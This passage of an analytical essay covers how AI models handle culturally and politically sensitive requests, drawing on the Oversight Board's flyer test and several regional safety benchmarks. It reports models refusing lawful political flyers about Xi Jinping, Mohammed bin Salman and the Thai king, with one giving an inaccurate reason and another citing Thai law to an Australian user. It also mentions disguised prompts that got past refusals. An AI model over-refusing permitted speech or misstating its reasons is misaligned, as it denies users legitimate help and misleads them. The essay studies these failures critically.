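|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The Board asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 five times each for flyers against five leaders. The model made every flyer against Donald Trump and King Charles but refused every request for one against Xi Jinping, Mohammed bin Salman or the king of Thailand, sometimes saying that it never made such material about any political leader. Gemini 3 Pro told a user in Australia that it could not violate Thailand's lèse-majesté laws, which forbid insulting the monarchy.

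The results for Taiwan are evidence against the idea that American developers are obeying foreign governments. Taiwan does not punish criticism of its leaders, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten. The models may have learned from their training data to treat anything to do with Taiwan as delicate. Another possible reason is the user's safety. When models advised against joining a protest in a restrictive country, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for the permissive countries. However, the Board warns that a model's stated reasons are not a reliable guide to the real ones.

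States can also influence American models through training data. Fortune (2026) describes a *Nature* paper that found several Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media, at rates of 3% to nearly 10%. Data coverage and state pressure are hard to separate here because the state produced some of the data.

State pressure, then, best explains political refusals by Chinese models, while the developers' own choices better explain those by American models. Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI face much the same foreign governments and train on much the same web, but only Google's and Meta's models in the table refused far more often for the restrictive countries. OpenAI and xAI must have trained their models differently, although they may not have had Thailand or Saudi Arabia in mind.

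### Local insults, taboos and rumours

Gemini 3 Pro applied the Thai taboo too widely, but many other local harms go undetected. In September 2015, a mob in Dadri, near Delhi, killed a Muslim man, Mohammad Akhlaq, after a rumour that his family had slaughtered a cow. A model that writes a message telling neighbours what a named Muslim family keeps in its fridge could help start a similar attack, even though the request mentions only food.

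Caste insults, like the Rwandan word *inyenzi*, are hard for filters and translators to handle because the same word can be harmless or insulting depending on how it is used. *Chamar* is the name of a community that traditionally worked with leather, and many of its members use it for themselves. In India, shouting the name at a member of the community in public to humiliate them can be a crime.

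Safety tests translated from English also carry American assumptions. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) lists perfectly translated prompts that still make little sense outside the United States. One is a Bengali request for the US Social Security number of Ben Sasse, a former senator. A model that doesn't refuse may simply not have connected the number with identity theft.

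Regional tests can have the same fault on a smaller scale. *IndicSafe* (2026) covers South Asian languages, and its translators were told to adapt English prompts to local usage without softening the harm. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), which introduces a test written directly in Bengali, objects that the categories in *IndicSafe* are Indian and leave out harms specific to Bangladesh. These include fraud on the mobile payment service bKash, *hundi* (an informal and often illegal way to send money) and the use of formalin, a toxic preservative, on food.

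Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built *XL-SafetyBench*, a broader test that covers ten countries, each in its main language. They used a language model with web search to propose local taboos and laws, then had two native speakers per country choose the best. Each taboo became a small detail in a larger, innocent request. For example, a Turkish user might ask for help planning an event and mention in passing that she will throw away the leftover bread, which many Turks consider disrespectful. The test measures how often the tested model points out the problem.

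On average, ten leading models recognized 69.5% of the American taboos, 59.8% of the Korean ones, 38.5% of the Turkish ones and 37.7% of the Indian ones. Asking about the same taboos directly, instead of hiding them, raised recognition across all ten countries from 49.9% to 83.2%. The models therefore often failed to apply information they could give when asked, which an ordinary quiz about customs would not have shown.

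The same project tested harmful requests that depend on local institutions. One concerned fraud with *jeonse*, the large deposit that many Korean tenants pay instead of monthly rent, which a translated English list of scams would not include. The prompts, disguised to get past refusals, succeeded 52.8% of the time for South Korea and 34.5% for the United States. *KSAFE-MM* (2026), a Korean test with 14,135 samples that combine pictures and text, also found weaknesses that tests based only on translation often miss.

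Having local speakers write the prompts doesn't always make a test harder. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested filters on material from seven Southeast Asian countries, scoring them out of 100 on how well they caught harmful prompts without flagging safe ones. The larger version of Llama Guard 3 scored 93.9 on ordinary English safety prompts and 97.3 on the English versions of prompts that native speakers wrote about local topics. Its score dropped to 56.7 on requests for text encouraging a local taboo, such as an article presenting a forbidden act as good manners. In the local languages it scored 47.4.

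Part of this drop may come from the score itself, which falls automatically when a set contains fewer harmful prompts. The annotators could not agree on many of the taboo requests, and the researchers counted those as safe. Still, the filter did badly even in English, so translation can't be the main problem. Its training data probably contained no examples of these harms.

Data coverage best explains this kind of failure, provided that "data" includes safety examples and tests. Web text alone predicts the results poorly. Japanese has nearly seven times as many pages in Common Crawl as Korean, but the models detected fewer Japanese sensitivities (51.5%) than Korean ones. The scenarios for the two countries may not have been equally difficult, however. A developer's home culture doesn't seem to help much either. Mistral Large 3, from a Paris company, detected 11% of the French sensitivities,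 while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 67%.

*Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (2025) describes teams that dealt systematically with accuracy and obvious dangers but did not address caste bias because they lacked time and resources. The teams were building for non-Western users, so they probably knew that caste mattered. A large American company has more money for this work, but it has less reason to think of caste.

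### The same policy everywhere or local rules

Better tests would show developers what offends people in each country. Developers would still have to decide which offences a model should help to prevent, and people disagree about whether the answer should be the same everywhere.

Supporters of a single policy for all countries argue that people have the same rights wherever they live. A woman in a country with no law against fake nude pictures suffers as much from one as a woman in London. The same argument applies to speech. The Oversight Board relies on Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that protects the right to seek, receive and share information. The Board argues that laws against criticising rulers are incompatible with the treaty, so a company that builds them into its model helps to violate its users' rights. The Board's own test suggests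 that such rules also affect users in other countries, so someone in Brisbane who wants to protest lawfully against the Saudi government may get less help because of Saudi laws.

Local rules give governments a way to censor, because once a company agrees to respect each country's norms, the government will usually define them. All five of the restrictive countries in the Board's test have laws that describe criticism as an insult, a threat to order or both. Nobody would ask a Thai student who wants to reform the monarchy to write the Thai version of the policy, although she belongs to Thai culture too.

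Supporters of local rules can reply that no policy is neutral. A San Francisco company that treats blasphemy as free speech and a bare breast as indecent is exporting American norms, even if it calls them global. International law doesn't settle every disagreement. Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires countries to prohibit incitement to national, racial or religious hatred, but the United States ratified the treaty with a reservation to that article because it protects more of this speech. Germany's elected parliament had good reason to restrict Nazi symbols, and it is hard to see why a Californian company's judgment should count for more.

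People who write a single policy also misjudge harms they don't understand, as the Dadri and *jeonse* examples suggest. Tasawong and colleagues therefore used a local standard in their test. A text counted as safe only if it was "culturally appropriate for people who live in that country", according to the country's traditions as well as its laws.

This standard is difficult to apply, and even the researchers' own annotators disagreed about whether criticism of the Thai royal family was safe. The researchers note that insulting the royal family is illegal in Thailand but criticising it is not, and they gave such cases a separate "sensitive" label. A majority vote among four annotators can't establish what a country of about 70 million people finds acceptable. A company would also have to decide without the "sensitive" label, because its model either writes the text or doesn't.

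Much of the disagreement disappears if a policy separates rules from the knowledge needed to apply them. A rule against inciting violence towards a religious group can be the same in India and the United States, but the model has to recognise that a rumour about beef can incite violence in a place like Dadri, in India. An ordinary rule against hate speech can also cover caste insults. This approach addresses the complaint about misjudged harms without giving any government control over the rules, but it costs money for local experts and tests. It doesn't help with blasphemy, lèse-majesté or Nazi symbols, where people who understand the facts still want different rules.

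For those cases, one compromise is a universal minimum with local additions. The minimum would cover harms that nearly every country condemns, such as sexual images of children, fake nudes of real people and incitement to violence. A country could then add restrictions for users on its own territory. Social media companies already do something similar when they hide a post only in one country, which the Oversight Board regards as less restrictive than removing it for everyone. The Board also wants companies to publish how they respond to government demands, and to tell users when a law has affected an answer and which country's law it was. OpenAI already promises users part of this in its Model Spec.

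xAI's response to the Grok scandal had roughly this structure, with one restriction everywhere and another only where the law required it. It also showed how the compromise can go wrong. Because xAI didn't name the countries, neither users nor the people in the pictures could check whether it was following the local rules. It also left part of the protection against fake sexual pictures to local law, when there is a good case for putting all of it in the minimum.

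The compromise stops Thai law from affecting Australians, but Thais, who have the most reason to want a flyer, would still get no help with one. A company could refuse to add restrictions that violate human rights, but it would then be judging foreign laws, which supporters of local rules object to, and it might lose access to that country's market.

The other weakness is technical. A company can switch a filter on or off by country, but it can't easily do this with refusals it has trained into the model. If it releases that model openly, every copy will include the refusals. Liu and colleagues could not tell whether each refusal they measured came from the model or from a filter around it. But if a Brazilian company builds a chatbot on an open Chinese model, the chatbot could refuse to discuss a petition in Beijing even though no one in Brazil chose this.

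### Parody and fan works

Equal protection can mean giving every group as little protection as the least protected group has, or as much as the most protected has. The models in the Oversight Board's test could have treated all ten places equally by refusing 34% of requests about each. That would protect the king of Thailand no more than now, but British and American users would be refused many limericks they can now get. For political satire, most people outside those governments would prefer that models refuse requests about every place at the lower rate.

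Rules that protect individuals can also block satire. A cartoonist who shows a president in a swimsuit could be making a lawful political joke, but Grok's restriction on editing would stop her if she started from a photograph. A filter can detect the president and the swimsuit more easily than it can detect satire. xAI could make an exception for politicians, but female politicians, who are frequent targets of fake sexual pictures, would then lose protection.

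Fan works raise the same problem for copyright. Hundreds of thousands of people attend Comiket, a fair in Tokyo where fans sell comics about other people's characters. Japanese law has no general exception for parody, and many of these comics probably infringe copyright. Publishers mostly tolerate them, because fans are good customers and some later become professional artists. Blocking Goku in video generators as strictly as Sora 2 blocked Darth Vader at its launch would give Japanese owners equal protection, but it would also take away a freedom that those owners have informally allowed fans for decades.

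This kind of tolerance is possible only when owners can see a finished work and decide to ignore it, but a filter blocks the work before it exists. Owners could instead tell developers in advance which uses they accept, such as non-commercial jokes but not pornography. Altman's promise of finer control over characters suggested something similar. As with opt-outs, an artist working alone might never hear of the option, and the developer would then have to either leave her characters unprotected or block fans she would have welcomed.
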